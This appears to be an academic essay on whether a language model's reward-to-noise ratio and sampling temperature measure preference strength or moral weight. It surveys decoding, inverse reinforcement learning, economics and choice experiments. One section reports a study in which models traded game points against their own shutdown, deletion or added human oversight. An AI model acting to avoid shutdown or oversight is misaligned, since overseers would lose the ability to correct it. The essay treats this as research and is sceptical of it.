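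*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues) extends the idea to diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many steps. At each step, the method replaces the reference distribution with a geometric mixture of the reference and the preference-trained model. On several measures of image quality and how well images match their prompts, the results came close to those of models trained from scratch at other penalty strengths.

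These methods weaken the comparison between decoding and packing foam. An ordinary temperature setting can't change which of two options is more likely in a single choice, so there is at least a stable preference it could be masking. By contrast, moving λ from 1 to 2 in the running example changes the favoured option from B to A. Someone could reply that the operator is now running a different model made from two sets of weights. But in Zhu and colleagues' design, all the weights stay loaded at every setting, and only one number changes.

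### Whether a setting can change how much preferences count

Suppose ten agents each prefer B to A with log odds of 1, an eleventh prefers A to B with log odds of 2, and all eleven run at temperature 1. Someone who adds up preference strengths to decide between A and B gets 10 for B and 2 for A. If a customer lowers the eleventh agent's temperature to 0.1, its log odds become 20 and A wins. With greedy decoding, its log odds are infinite, so it outweighs any number of agents running at temperatures above zero.

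This is hard to believe. The customer may have only wanted repeatable answers. If agents' preferences matter morally, changing a configuration file shouldn't determine how much they matter, especially when the person changing it has an interest in the outcome.

A defender of this view could point out that outside interventions change human preferences too. A doctor can prescribe a drug that makes someone want a cigarette much more, which changes how much that desire counts. The comparison is less convincing for a single-token choice because temperature doesn't change anything like a craving there. Every calculation inside the network is the same at T = 0.1 as at T = 1.

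Even if the customer has replaced one agent with another, the customer could still create an agent with an overwhelming claim by typing a zero. Describing the change as a replacement might help, because then no agent's preference has grown, and people already create beings whose preferences differ in strength.

The objection may also count against anyone who uses the ratio to compare agents, including someone who locates it in the weights. A developer who retrains a model with one tenth of the β makes the reward-to-noise ratio ten times as large, and an operator who sets λ to 10 has the same effect on a single choice. If the retrained model's preferences count for ten times as much, it is hard to explain why those of the operator's version shouldn't, since the two behave identically. If neither change affects how much the preferences count, the trained ratio isn't a measure of moral weight.

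One way to remove the effect of temperature is to put all agents on a common scale before comparing them, for instance by dividing each agent's log odds by its largest. For single choices, this removes the effect of T at any temperature above zero, but when the reference model is uniform it also removes β. The rescaled log odds then show only how strong an agent's preferences are relative to each other, which can be calculated from the rewards alone.

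### The search for a privileged setting

The objection would be much weaker if one setting showed the agent's real preferences. A company that serves a model from its own computers could fix one temperature for all its customers, so that every user would get the same deployed policy. But the company could change the temperature the next day without changing the weights, so a fixed setting reflects the company's decision and not obviously anything about the agent. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can pick another temperature. Liu and colleagues note that developers of several open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, have published both the base and fine-tuned versions, which lets outsiders vary λ too.

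There is a stronger case for using the training temperature, which is normally 1. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts the KL-regularised objective with older theory, in which the best policy is typically deterministic. For example, a deterministic policy that maximised a safety reward would tend to avoid answering. On this account, the developer trained the model to have this randomness, and removing it moves the model away from its training target. The table shows this for the worked case with a uniform reference, a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5.

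| T | Average reward | KL penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

Only T = 1 gives the highest total, and at a training optimum this holds for any rewards and any reference model. But the argument assumes that the penalty is part of the agent's aims, though developers add it largely to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward. If the agent's aims consist of the reward alone, the best temperature here is zero. But in the example where the reference model favours the other option by 0.9 to 0.1, average reward keeps rising with temperature, towards one half, so the best temperature is the highest possible.

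Experiments don't single out one temperature either. The models tested in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) earned the most reward at T = 0.7, although they had been trained with a KL penalty. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026), Zhou, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen models on maths problems with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a training temperature of 1.0. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 for the 7-billion-parameter model before training and for three versions trained with an ordinary KL penalty.

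| Accuracy (%) | T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 52.4 | 46.8 | 32.8 | 0.4 |
| 7B, 8 attempts per training problem | 66.8 | 68.4 | 73.8 | 0.4 |
| 7B, 16 attempts per training problem | 73.0 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 10.6 |
| 32B, 8 attempts per training problem | 81.6 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 25.2 |

Of these four temperatures, the 7B model did best at the training temperature, T = 1, when trained on eight attempts per problem, but at 0.6 when trained on sixteen, so the results don't consistently support T = 1. The 32B model's scores at 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0 differed by only a point or so, which on 500 problems could easily be chance. The KL coefficient was the same in all three runs, so it can't explain why the best temperature changed. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with one on the model's probabilities for the questions, the 7B model scored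 81.6% at both 0.1 and 0.6 and 79.0% at 1.0.

Longer training changed the effect of temperature again. With the ordinary penalty, accuracy at high temperatures fell sharply after 400 steps, and the decline later spread to all temperatures. Zhou and colleagues also complain that earlier work often omits the temperature, which makes results hard to compare.

The 2023 and 2026 results aren't directly comparable, because one experiment scored answers with a reward model and the other counted correct solutions to maths problems. Still, they show that a KL penalty in training doesn't by itself make any particular temperature the best.

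The best temperature also depends on how many attempts the user allows. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) studied tasks that count as solved if at least one of K answers is correct. They tested four models on programming, maths and questions about what people believe others believe, typically drawing 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak. Either the model was always right at T = 0 and got worse as the temperature rose, or it was always wrong at T = 0 and did best at some higher temperature.

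The better temperature can depend on K. Suppose a model always solves one problem at T = 0 and solves it 60% of the time at T = 1. It never solves a second, harder problem at T = 0 but solves it 5% of the time at T = 1. With one attempt at each problem, it solves half of them on average at T = 0 and about a third at T = 1. With fifty attempts at each, it still solves half on average at T = 0 but 96% at T = 1.

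Orly and colleagues found that the best settings depend more on K, the number of attempts, than on how hard the individual questions are. The best mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K, but its advantage over a single temperature tuned to K was much smaller. They also report that using a single fixed temperature remains standard practice. If the best-performing temperature revealed an agent's true preference strength, that strength would change whenever a user allowed more attempts.

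A developer can also train a model for a particular decoding procedure. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers best-of-N, in which software draws N answers, scores them and returns the best, and its reverse, worst-of-N, which describes an attacker who asks repeatedly and keeps the most harmful answer. In the worked case, the model picks the better option 88% of the time at T = 1. Best-of-4 returns the worse option only if all four draws produce it, so the better option appears 99.98% of the time, with log odds of 8.5. With the same weights and temperature, worst-of-4 returns the better option 60% of the time, with log odds of 0.41.

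Balashankar and colleagues treat decoding as a function that turns the trained policy into the deployed policy. They aim to maximise how often the deployed model's answer beats one from the reference model under the same decoding, minus β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference. They prove that the solution is an ordinary KL-regularised optimum with a transformed reward R:

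π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

R(y) is the rate at which the deployed win rate changes as training gives more probability to y. R and the optimal policy depend on each other, and solving for both is infeasible for a real model. A practical method instead replaces each answer's score with the share of reference answers it beats, adjusts that number to suit the decoding procedure, and then trains as usual. For best-of-N and worst-of-N, the resulting models had win rates 3–8% better than other leading methods. The equation for R requires the deployed policy to change smoothly with the trained one, which rules out greedy decoding because its output can change abruptly when two logits cross.

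A similar approach would work for temperature in a single choice. A developer who wants a deployed log-odds gap of 2, and expects the customer to use T = 0.5, can train the logits to differ by 1. Anyone who then interpreted the weights assuming T = 1 would find a preference half as strong as the developer intended. The planned temperature therefore seems a better guide to the developer's intent than the training temperature or the temperature that scores best on a test.

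However, the plan isn't recorded in the weights any more than the training temperature is. A planned setting may also have little to do with what the model is for. A developer who trains against worst-of-N is preparing for a procedure an attacker would choose, and it would be strange if that procedure determined how strong the agent's preferences are.

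## The view that no noise ratio measures preference strength

The same doubt applies to β. A developer chooses it for practical reasons, as an operator chooses T, and those reasons may have nothing to do with how much the agent prefers one option to another. If so, the ratio doesn't measure preference strength, whether it belongs to the weights or to the deployed system.

### What β is for

One practical reason to change β, the weight on the entropy bonus, is robustness. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained one policy with an entropy bonus and one without to push a puck to a goal, and then put a barrier in the way. The policy without the bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier. The policy with the bonus had learned many routes and often got past it. A developer who expects barriers should therefore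 choose a larger β, which lowers the reward-to-noise ratio even though reaching the goal is as important as before.

Eysenbach and Levine also prove that reward plus an entropy bonus equals the reward a policy can guarantee against an adversary who may alter the rewards within certain limits. Their theorem uses a coefficient of 1, but it adapts easily to the worked case, where the rewards are 1 and 0, β is 0.5 and the reference model is uniform. The adversary may choose any new rewards for which the average of exp([old reward − new reward]/β) over the two options is at most 1. Against a policy that always picks the better option, the adversary can cut that option's reward to 0.65. Against the policy that picks it 88% of the time, the worst the adversary can do is set both rewards to 0.72. Reward minus penalty gave the same totals for these two policies.

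So the 12% of choices that go to the worse option protect against errors in the reward, and a larger β gives more protection. On this reading, β reflects how much the developer distrusts the reward function, and a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is nearly indifferent between the options. But Eysenbach and Levine's proof covers changes in the environment, as opposed to the reward, only if the agent is trained on a more pessimistic reward function, and their experiments showed robustness only for fairly large coefficients.

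Many popular implementations adjust β during training until the policy's entropy meets a target, instead of having the developer set it. A choice between two options has an entropy of 0.37 when the better one has a probability of 0.88. If the target is 0.37, a single choice gets a reward-to-noise ratio of 2 whether the reward gap is 0.001 or 1,000, because the software sets β to half the gap. If the task contains many choices, the target applies to their average entropy, so larger reward gaps still produce higher ratios, but the target determines the overall level of the ratios.

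β's origin outside the agent isn't enough reason to dismiss it. The developer also chooses the rewards, and people's desires are still their own even though many come from evolution and upbringing. A better argument is based on what β does. Raising the reward for charging changes how much sweeping a robot would give up in order to charge. But with a uniform reference model and a single choice, lowering β multiplies every log-odds gap by the same number, so the robot would give up exactly as much sweeping as before.

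A defender of the ratio can reply that an agent caring more about everything would look just like this. Two people might make all the same sacrifices, one passionately and the other with little feeling. The dispute is whether an agent has an overall level of caring beyond its trade-offs and, if it does, whether noise indicates it.

### Inferring reward from noisy choices

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. To do this they need to assume how the agent turns rewards into choices, including how noisy it is. If the assumed noise level is right, noisy behaviour reveals a great deal. Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy trained with an entropy bonus determines the reward function up to two kinds of change:

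- **Potential shaping** pays the agent for entering a state and charges it for leaving. For example, a robot could gain 5 points on entering the kitchen and lose 5 on leaving, with a small adjustment for discounting.
- **Redistribution over next states** moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. An action with two equally likely results could pay 1 for each, or 2 for one and nothing for the other.

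The list does not include multiplying all the rewards by ten. If an observer sees the better option chosen 88% of the time, and knows that β is 0.5 and the reference is uniform, they can conclude that the reward gap is 1.

A policy that always acts optimally is much less informative, because many very different reward functions make the same actions best. Skalse and colleagues find the same contrast when a person compares pairs of behaviours. Error-free comparisons give only an order, whereas comparisons with softmax errors also show the size of the differences, because people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. They warn that this depends on the precise form of the noise. If a rater pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the options, the error rate would not show the size of the differences.

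In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what happens when the observer's assumptions are wrong. Suppose an agent with a uniform reference model has log odds of 2 for A over B and 1 for B over C. The rewards the observer infers from these odds depend on the β the observer assumes.

| Assumed β | Inferred gap, A over B | Inferred gap, B over C | First gap divided by second |
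|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

A wrong β multiplies the whole inferred reward function by a constant, so the observer still ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that the noise level is the only part of the agent's decision rule that an observer can get wrong and still be guaranteed a correct ranking. This holds even if the noise level varies with the reward function in ways the observer doesn't know. An observer who is wrong about the discount factor, or about how actions change the world, may infer a reward function whose optimal policies differ from those of the true one.

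These results count against the ratio as an absolute measure. The overall scale of the inferred reward is the only feature that depends entirely on the assumed noise, and the only one that does not affect which policies are better. Skalse and Abate build a family of distance measures that divide out the scale of reward functions before comparing them. Under any of these measures, two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies alike. A small distance is also necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss from optimising one reward function in place of the other.

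Skalse and Abate prove that any continuous decision rule that ignores the scale of rewards produces the same policy for every reward function, so designing such a rule doesn't avoid the problem. If all the rewards shrink towards zero, a rule that ignores scale gives the same policy throughout, and by continuity it must also give that policy when the rewards are exactly zero. This holds whatever the rewards were to begin with, so they make no difference to the policy. An agent whose choice probabilities respond smoothly to its rewards must therefore also respond to their scale, so its behaviour will always seem to express some absolute magnitude. The proof doesn't apply to greedy decoding, because its choices change abruptly.

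### Scale and variance in logit models

Economists have the same problem when they study people. Suppose that, in one city, each extra minute on the bus lowers the log odds of taking it by 0.10, and each extra pound on the fare lowers them by 0.40. In a second city, the figures are 0.05 and 0.20. Commuters in both cities would accept four more minutes on the bus to save a pound. The second city's figures are half as large either because its commuters care half as much about both time and money, or because they face twice as much variation from things the economist didn't record, such as the weather or a heavy bag, and both explanations predict the same choices.

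Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* explains the usual remedy, which is to fix the error's variance by convention. In a logit model the convention is π²/6, the variance of a standard Gumbel variable. The estimated coefficients then measure utility in units of noise, as the reward-to-noise ratio does.

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere described a test for comparing groups in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993). It allows one data set to be noisier than the other by a constant factor, then checks whether the coefficients are otherwise equal. The two cities would pass, and an analyst would normally conclude that their commuters have the same tastes and different amounts of noise.

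That conclusion goes beyond the data, which would look the same if people in the second city cared less about everything. But economists have good reason to prefer it, since a commuter whose heavy bag wasn't recorded doesn't care less about money. With a language model, an observer who knows T can recover the logit gap but can't tell how much of it comes from the rewards and how much from β.

### Just noticeable differences

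Other economists treat noise as the natural unit of preference. Francis Edgeworth proposed in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) that the smallest increases in pleasure a person can perceive should count as equal, for all pleasures and all people. Yew-Kwang Ng gave this a formal defence in *Bentham or Bergson?* (1975). He started from the fact that people can't tell very similar outcomes apart, and added the premise that, roughly, society should prefer a change if at least half of its members prefer it and the rest are indifferent. From this he derived a rule that adds up everyone's utility, counted in just noticeable steps. Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa have since defended a related rule, which weights each person's utility by the inverse of the smallest difference that person notices.

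The reward-to-noise ratio converts easily into just-noticeable steps. Psychologists often call a difference just noticeable when people get it right 75% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of log 3, or about 1.10. With a uniform reference and T = 1, a ratio of 2 is then about 1.8 steps and a ratio of 20 is about 18. Anyone who accepts Edgeworth's unit can treat the ratio as a real measure of preference strength, and even use it to compare agents.

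But the number of steps depends on the operator's settings, as the deployed log odds do. Sampling at T = 0.5 turns 1.8 steps into 3.6, and greedy decoding makes the number infinite. Counting steps only at T = 1 again requires a reason to privilege one temperature.

Gérard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) is often cited in support of reading preference strength from choice frequencies. Debreu's main condition is that if someone picks A over B at least as reliably as C over D, they also pick A over C at least as reliably as B over D. He proved that if this holds and there are enough intermediate options, the options can be assigned utilities so that a larger difference in utility always goes with a more reliable choice. These utilities are unique apart from their zero point and unit.

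Softmax sampling meets Debreu's main condition at every temperature above zero, because each choice probability depends only on the difference between two logits. Changing the temperature T makes all the choices more or less reliable but keeps their order of reliability the same, so the same utilities fit the model at T = 0.5 and at T = 1. Debreu's theorem therefore supports comparing the strengths of one agent's preferences. It doesn't provide a unit of strength, so it can't support the claim that a ratio of 2 indicates a weak preference or 20 a strong one.

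The usual objection to all these measures is that how reliably someone chooses an option need not match how much the choice matters to them. Nearly everyone offered £10 or £10.01 will take the extra penny every time, though hardly anyone cares about it. Someone choosing between two risky operations may be almost equally likely to pick either, even though the choice matters more to them than any other they will make. They may also very strongly prefer either operation to no treatment, so a near tie between two options is little evidence of how much the person cares about what is at stake.

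Another objection is that using just noticeable steps as the unit is unfair. A wine expert who can distinguish fifty grades of Burgundy would have more at stake in a glass than a guest who can distinguish three, even if the guest enjoys the best one just as much. Argenziano and Gilboa's weights have this consequence by design.

*Use preferences and agency for ethics, not sentience*, an essay on the blog Splitting Infinity, rejects intensity for a different reason. An animal that loves bananas and likes apples 10% less makes the same choices as one that is lukewarm about bananas and likes apples 10% less. The essay suggests defining "more preferences" as being indifferent less often. A turtle that cares only about lettuce and sunshine then has fewer preferences than people, who have opinions about politics on the other side of the world.

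The fruit example assumes choices without noise. If both animals had the same softmax noise, the one that loved bananas would pick them more reliably, because 10% of a large value is more than 10% of a small one. But nobody could infer from the choices that it loved bananas more without assuming equal noise, and the second group of commuters might violate that assumption. The essay adds that any system that gives weight to intensity rewards people for exaggerating. A developer could exaggerate a language model's preferences by training it with a smaller β.

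### Trade-offs

A better way to measure strength is to ask what an agent would give up. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to do this with gambles. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Offer it a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and vary p until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at p = 0.7, then

value(B) = 0.7 × value(A) + 0.3 × value(C)

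and B lies 70% of the way from C to A.

In a one-token choice, this measurement doesn't depend on temperature. For example, suppose a model is trained with a uniform reference and β = 0.5, and the rewards are 5 for A, 3.5 for B and 0 for C. The gamble's expected reward is 5p, so its logit exceeds B's by (5p − 3.5)/0.5, or 10p − 7.

| Chance of A in the gamble | Logit gap | Picks gamble, T = 0.5 | Picks gamble, T = 1 | Picks gamble, T = 2 | Greedy decoding |
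|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | never |
| 0.6 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 | never |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 | always |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 | always |

Temperature affects how steeply the choices change but not where they switch, because the difference between the options is zero at the switching point, and zero divided by any T is still zero. The measurement works even under greedy decoding, where an observer who halves the remaining range with each question needs seven answers to locate the switching point to within one percentage point. The switching point therefore measures a kind of preference strength that does not depend on the operator's choice of temperature, and that the bank's chatbot and the games studio's would share.

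The switching point also stays the same at every β, but only if the reference model is neutral. Suppose the reference model prefers the token for the certain option by 9 to 1. The agent is then indifferent when (5p − 3.5)/β = log 9, which happens at p = 0.92 when β is 0.5 and at p = 0.81 when β is 0.25. If the bias is towards a letter, such as "A" over "B", the experimenter can swap the letters and repeat the test. At β = 0.5 the second switching point is 0.48, and the average of the two is 0.70. Swapping doesn't help if the reference model favours certainty itself, and it is then unclear whether the bias is a measurement error or part of what the agent prefers.

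Attitudes to risk cause a similar difficulty in people. Someone who is indifferent between 49 apples for certain and a 70% chance of 100 apples may value each additional apple less than the last. If the value of apples grows with the square root of their number, 49 apples are worth 7 and 100 are worth 10, so a 70% chance of 100 is also worth 7 and the switching point is 0.7. But someone who values every apple equally and dislikes gambling could give the same answer. The test therefore measures strength only for an agent that has no separate attitude to risk, or whose attitude the observer knows. The ideal KL-regularised agent has no such attitude towards reward in a single choice because its training objective averages rewards over chance outcomes.

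The switching point does not depend on T when the model answers with a single token. If the model reasons before answering, however, temperature can move the switching point, just as it changed the favoured answer in the earlier example with three checks.

Trade-offs also do not provide a common unit. An agent with rewards of 5,000, 3,500 and 0 would accept and refuse the same gambles as the agent in the table. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that even complete information about an agent's preferences between lotteries does not determine the scale of its reward function, some forms of potential shaping, or the rewards for situations the agent can never reach.

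Our need for an absolute measure of preference strength doesn't make a proposed measure accurate, though some people will keep looking for one because strength seems to matter most in conflicts between agents. Someone who locates preference strength in trade-offs has to compare agents by other means, such as giving each agent's most and least preferred outcomes the same values, or looking for affect, as Mogensen recommends. The reward-to-noise ratio seems to avoid this step only because using it assumes that equal noise means equal caring.

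### Experiments with stipulated pain

Researchers have started to look for trade-offs in language models. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from animal research that tests, for example, whether an animal will tolerate worse temperatures for better food. They told nine models to pick 1, 2 or 3, to score that many points, and to aim for the highest score. In some prompts, picking 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain", with an intensity from 1 to 10 or a description from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In others, picking 2 brought pleasure. They asked each question 50 times at a sampling temperature of 1. When the prompt mentioned no pain or pleasure, every model picked 3 every time.

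They fitted a logistic regression in which the log odds of picking 3 are b₀ + b₁ × intensity, and calculated the switching point as −b₀/b₁. On the numerical pain scale, six of the nine models became significantly less likely to pick 3 as the pain rose.

| Model | Change in log odds of picking 3 per unit of pain | Did most answers switch away from 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.79 | yes |
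| GPT-4o | −1.61 | yes |
| Command R+ | −1.46 | yes |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.18 | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.86 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.11 | no |

The switching point describes the trade, because it gives the intensity of pain that outweighs the one point a model gains by picking 3 over 2. Halving T in a one-token choice between two options would double both b₀ and b₁, which would change the slope but not the switching point. A slope 25 times as steep therefore doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet minded pain 25 times as much as the small Llama model did.

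This independence holds only if the model is in effect choosing between two options, but Keeling and colleagues counted answers of 1 and refusals together with answers of 2. If 3 gets 50% of the answers at T = 1 and the other two digits get 25% each, then 3 gets 67% at T = 0.5, so the point at which 3 loses its majority depends on the temperature. Refusals can matter a lot too. Claude 3 Opus never picked 3 on the verbal pain scale, and it refused to play 78% of the time for "extremely intense" pain but only 8% of the time for "excruciating" pain.

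Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the verbal scale show the advantage of switching points. At each level of pain, it chose 3 in either all 50 answers or none. A logistic regression can't fit a finite slope to such data, because a steeper slope always fits better, so a measure based on noise would be infinite or undefined. The point where the answers switched is still easy to see.

The experiment did not find a switch point for every model. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always put points ahead of pleasure. For these models, the experiment only bounds the switch point, much as repeated greedy choices only bound a logit gap.

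Keeling and colleagues suggest that some models have detailed representations of how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, which a model could have learned from human writing. They don't claim to have measured felt pain, and there is a similar doubt about whether they measured preference. The prompt gave the model a goal and then a reason to abandon it, so a switch could reflect a prediction of what a sensible person would do in the game, or of what the user wants.

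### Experiments with deletion and lost computing power

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with things that could plausibly matter to an AI system. In five versions, picking 3 brought either reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, picking 2 brought free time. They tested eight models at eleven intensities from 0 to 10, with 50 samples at each.

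Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, and 15 of these had a switching point within the scale. Only five met the researchers' standard for coherent preferences, and 26 showed no trade-off. A model that had avoided deletion only to keep earning points should have stopped avoiding it when told that the round was the last, but the results did not fit this purely strategic explanation.

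The count of five probably understates how many of the models made consistent trade-offs. A model qualified only if its share of answers moved in one direction across all eleven intensities. With 50 samples per intensity, chance can easily break that pattern. If a model's probability of picking 3 falls from 0.95 to 0.94 between two neighbouring intensities, it will give more 3s at the second about a third of the time. GPT-4o's answers about deletion covered the whole range from always to never, with a switching point of 3.9, but they counted as a weak trade-off because they did not move steadily in one direction. Sampling at a lower temperature would remove much of this unsteadiness without changing the logits, so the result of the coherence test depends partly on T.

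Two of the Claude models switched completely between neighbouring intensities of deletion, Claude Opus 4.1 at about 0.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 4.5. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret the second figure as a nearly 50% risk of deletion. If the intensities are probabilities and the models maximise expected points, each model switches where the expected loss from deletion equals one extra point. Deletion is then equivalent to losing about 1/0.45, or 2.2 points, for Sonnet 4.5 and about 1/0.05, or 20 points, for Opus 4.1.

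These exchange rates between deletion and points don't show that Opus 4.1 minds deletion nine times as much. It might mind deletion just as much and care one ninth as much about points. The answers also treat deletion as equivalent to only 2.2 points in a made-up game, which makes it hard to believe they express how the model would value a real threat.

### Whether preferred outcomes raise effort

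People and animals work harder for what they want more, so effort might show preference strength without forced choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven language models. Each model first chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and the researchers fitted utilities to the choices. These utilities predicted an average of 94% of held-back choices, so each model's answers were very consistent.

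The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's work won. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged the two pieces without knowing which was which, over 8,400 pairs in all.

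| Comparison | Share of wins, first condition | Model–task combinations with a reliable gain |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for maximum effort against none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The plea for effort shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect the difference. The models also responded somewhat to outcomes. When the prize would fund something harmful, their work got worse, winning only 40.5% of the time against work from a prompt with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task, the only task where Zhou and Ackerman tried it.

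Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to choice frequencies, so a large utility gap means that the model reliably chose one outcome over the other. If that reliability measured how much the model wanted the outcome, larger gaps should have produced larger differences in the quality of its work, but the estimated trend was close to zero. Even an offer to save 1,000 human lives didn't produce better work than no offer.

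Zhou and Ackerman describe one other test from the same year, *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* by Slama, Souly and colleagues. It found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference can therefore guide a model's recommendations without affecting how hard it works.

The null result on effort is a problem for measures based on trade-offs as well as those based on noise. Both start from a model's choices between described outcomes, and the ranking of those outcomes, let alone the distances between them, had no detectable effect on the model's work. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models, and a preference that doesn't affect an essay could still affect what an agent does when it controls the outcome itself. But if effort is the test of how much an agent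 wants something, their experiments detected no preference strength that either method could measure.

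## Whether training leaves the ratio that the theory predicts

The ratio can belong to the weights or to the deployed system only if training produced a definite ratio. The formula for the ratio holds only at the exact optimum of the training objective, and *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) distinguishes that optimum from the sampled answers that a run uses to estimate the objective. A run can stop well short of the optimum, and many recent runs have no KL penalty, so they have no optimum of this kind.

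### Unfinished training

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats training as a smooth process, a natural-gradient flow, in which the KL penalty pulls the log odds between good and bad answers back towards the reference model's. The speed of the pull is β times the distance. In the same process, a reward gap pushes the log odds the other way at a constant speed equal to the gap. Putting the two together, after training for a time t the log odds have shifted by

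(reward gap/β) × (1 − exp(−βt))

The table uses a reward gap of 1. The unit of time is arbitrary and depends on the size of the updates.

| Training time | Shift in log odds, β = 0.5 | Shift in log odds, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 10 |

With the penalty, the shift in log odds approaches 2, the reward-to-noise ratio. β hardly matters early in the run, because the penalty is small while the model is still close to the reference. Without the penalty, the shift keeps growing, so its final size depends on when the developer stops training. A run with no penalty that stops at t = 2 leaves the same log odds as a finished run with β = 0.5.

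A defender of the ratio could accept this and replace 1/β with training time. This works exactly in the idealised process, where the unpenalised policy at time t is the reference policy multiplied by exp(t × reward) and rescaled, which is the KL-regularised optimum for β = 1/t. But it works only because the natural gradient corrects for the way softmax slows learning when a choice is already one-sided. Ordinary gradient steps on the two logits don't make that correction. With the same reward gap, a run just long enough to shift the log odds of an even choice by 2 would shift those of a choice that started at probability 0.1 by only 1.70. Subtracting the reference model's log odds would then no longer isolate the reward's contribution.

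There is some evidence that ordinary RLHF gets fairly close to its optimum. In the experiments on decoding-time realignment described earlier, models retrained at different values of β generally had win rates similar to those of the versions constructed with the formula. That would be surprising if β did not affect the weights. However, those runs all had a KL penalty, and the researchers compared win rates and answer lengths, which are much coarser measures than log odds.

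### Training without a KL penalty

Developers now train many reasoning models on problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with a known answer. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO's original objective includes a KL penalty.

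*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. The recipe scored 50% on the 2024 AIME competition, against 47% for DeepSeek's training of the same base model, with half as many steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the learned reward is accurate, but a program that checks answers stays reliable when the model's style changes. They set β to zero throughout, which also saves the memory a reference model would need.

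Several 2026 projects also train without a KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and maths problems, omits it because the reference model wouldn't fit on the team's two graphics cards. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) takes DAPO's objective as its baseline, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trains game-playing models with neither a penalty nor a reference model. But *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, keeps the penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. What the largest companies do is harder to know because, as *DAPO* points out, the published accounts of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 leave out key training details.

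When β is zero, calculating the reward-to-noise ratio means dividing by zero. The ideal policy always picks the option with the higher reward, and if the rewards are equal, the objective doesn't determine the odds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, and there are infinitely many such policies. In the earlier example, a KL penalty of any size preserves the reference model's 90–10 split between two correct proofs. Without the penalty, a model that always writes the first proof does as well as one that always writes the second.

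As a positive β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference model restricted to correct answers in their original proportions. He argues that real training may not end up there, because a network usually can't represent the filtered model exactly, and training then favours whichever imperfect policy scores best on the objective. His toy example has five answers, and the first three are correct.

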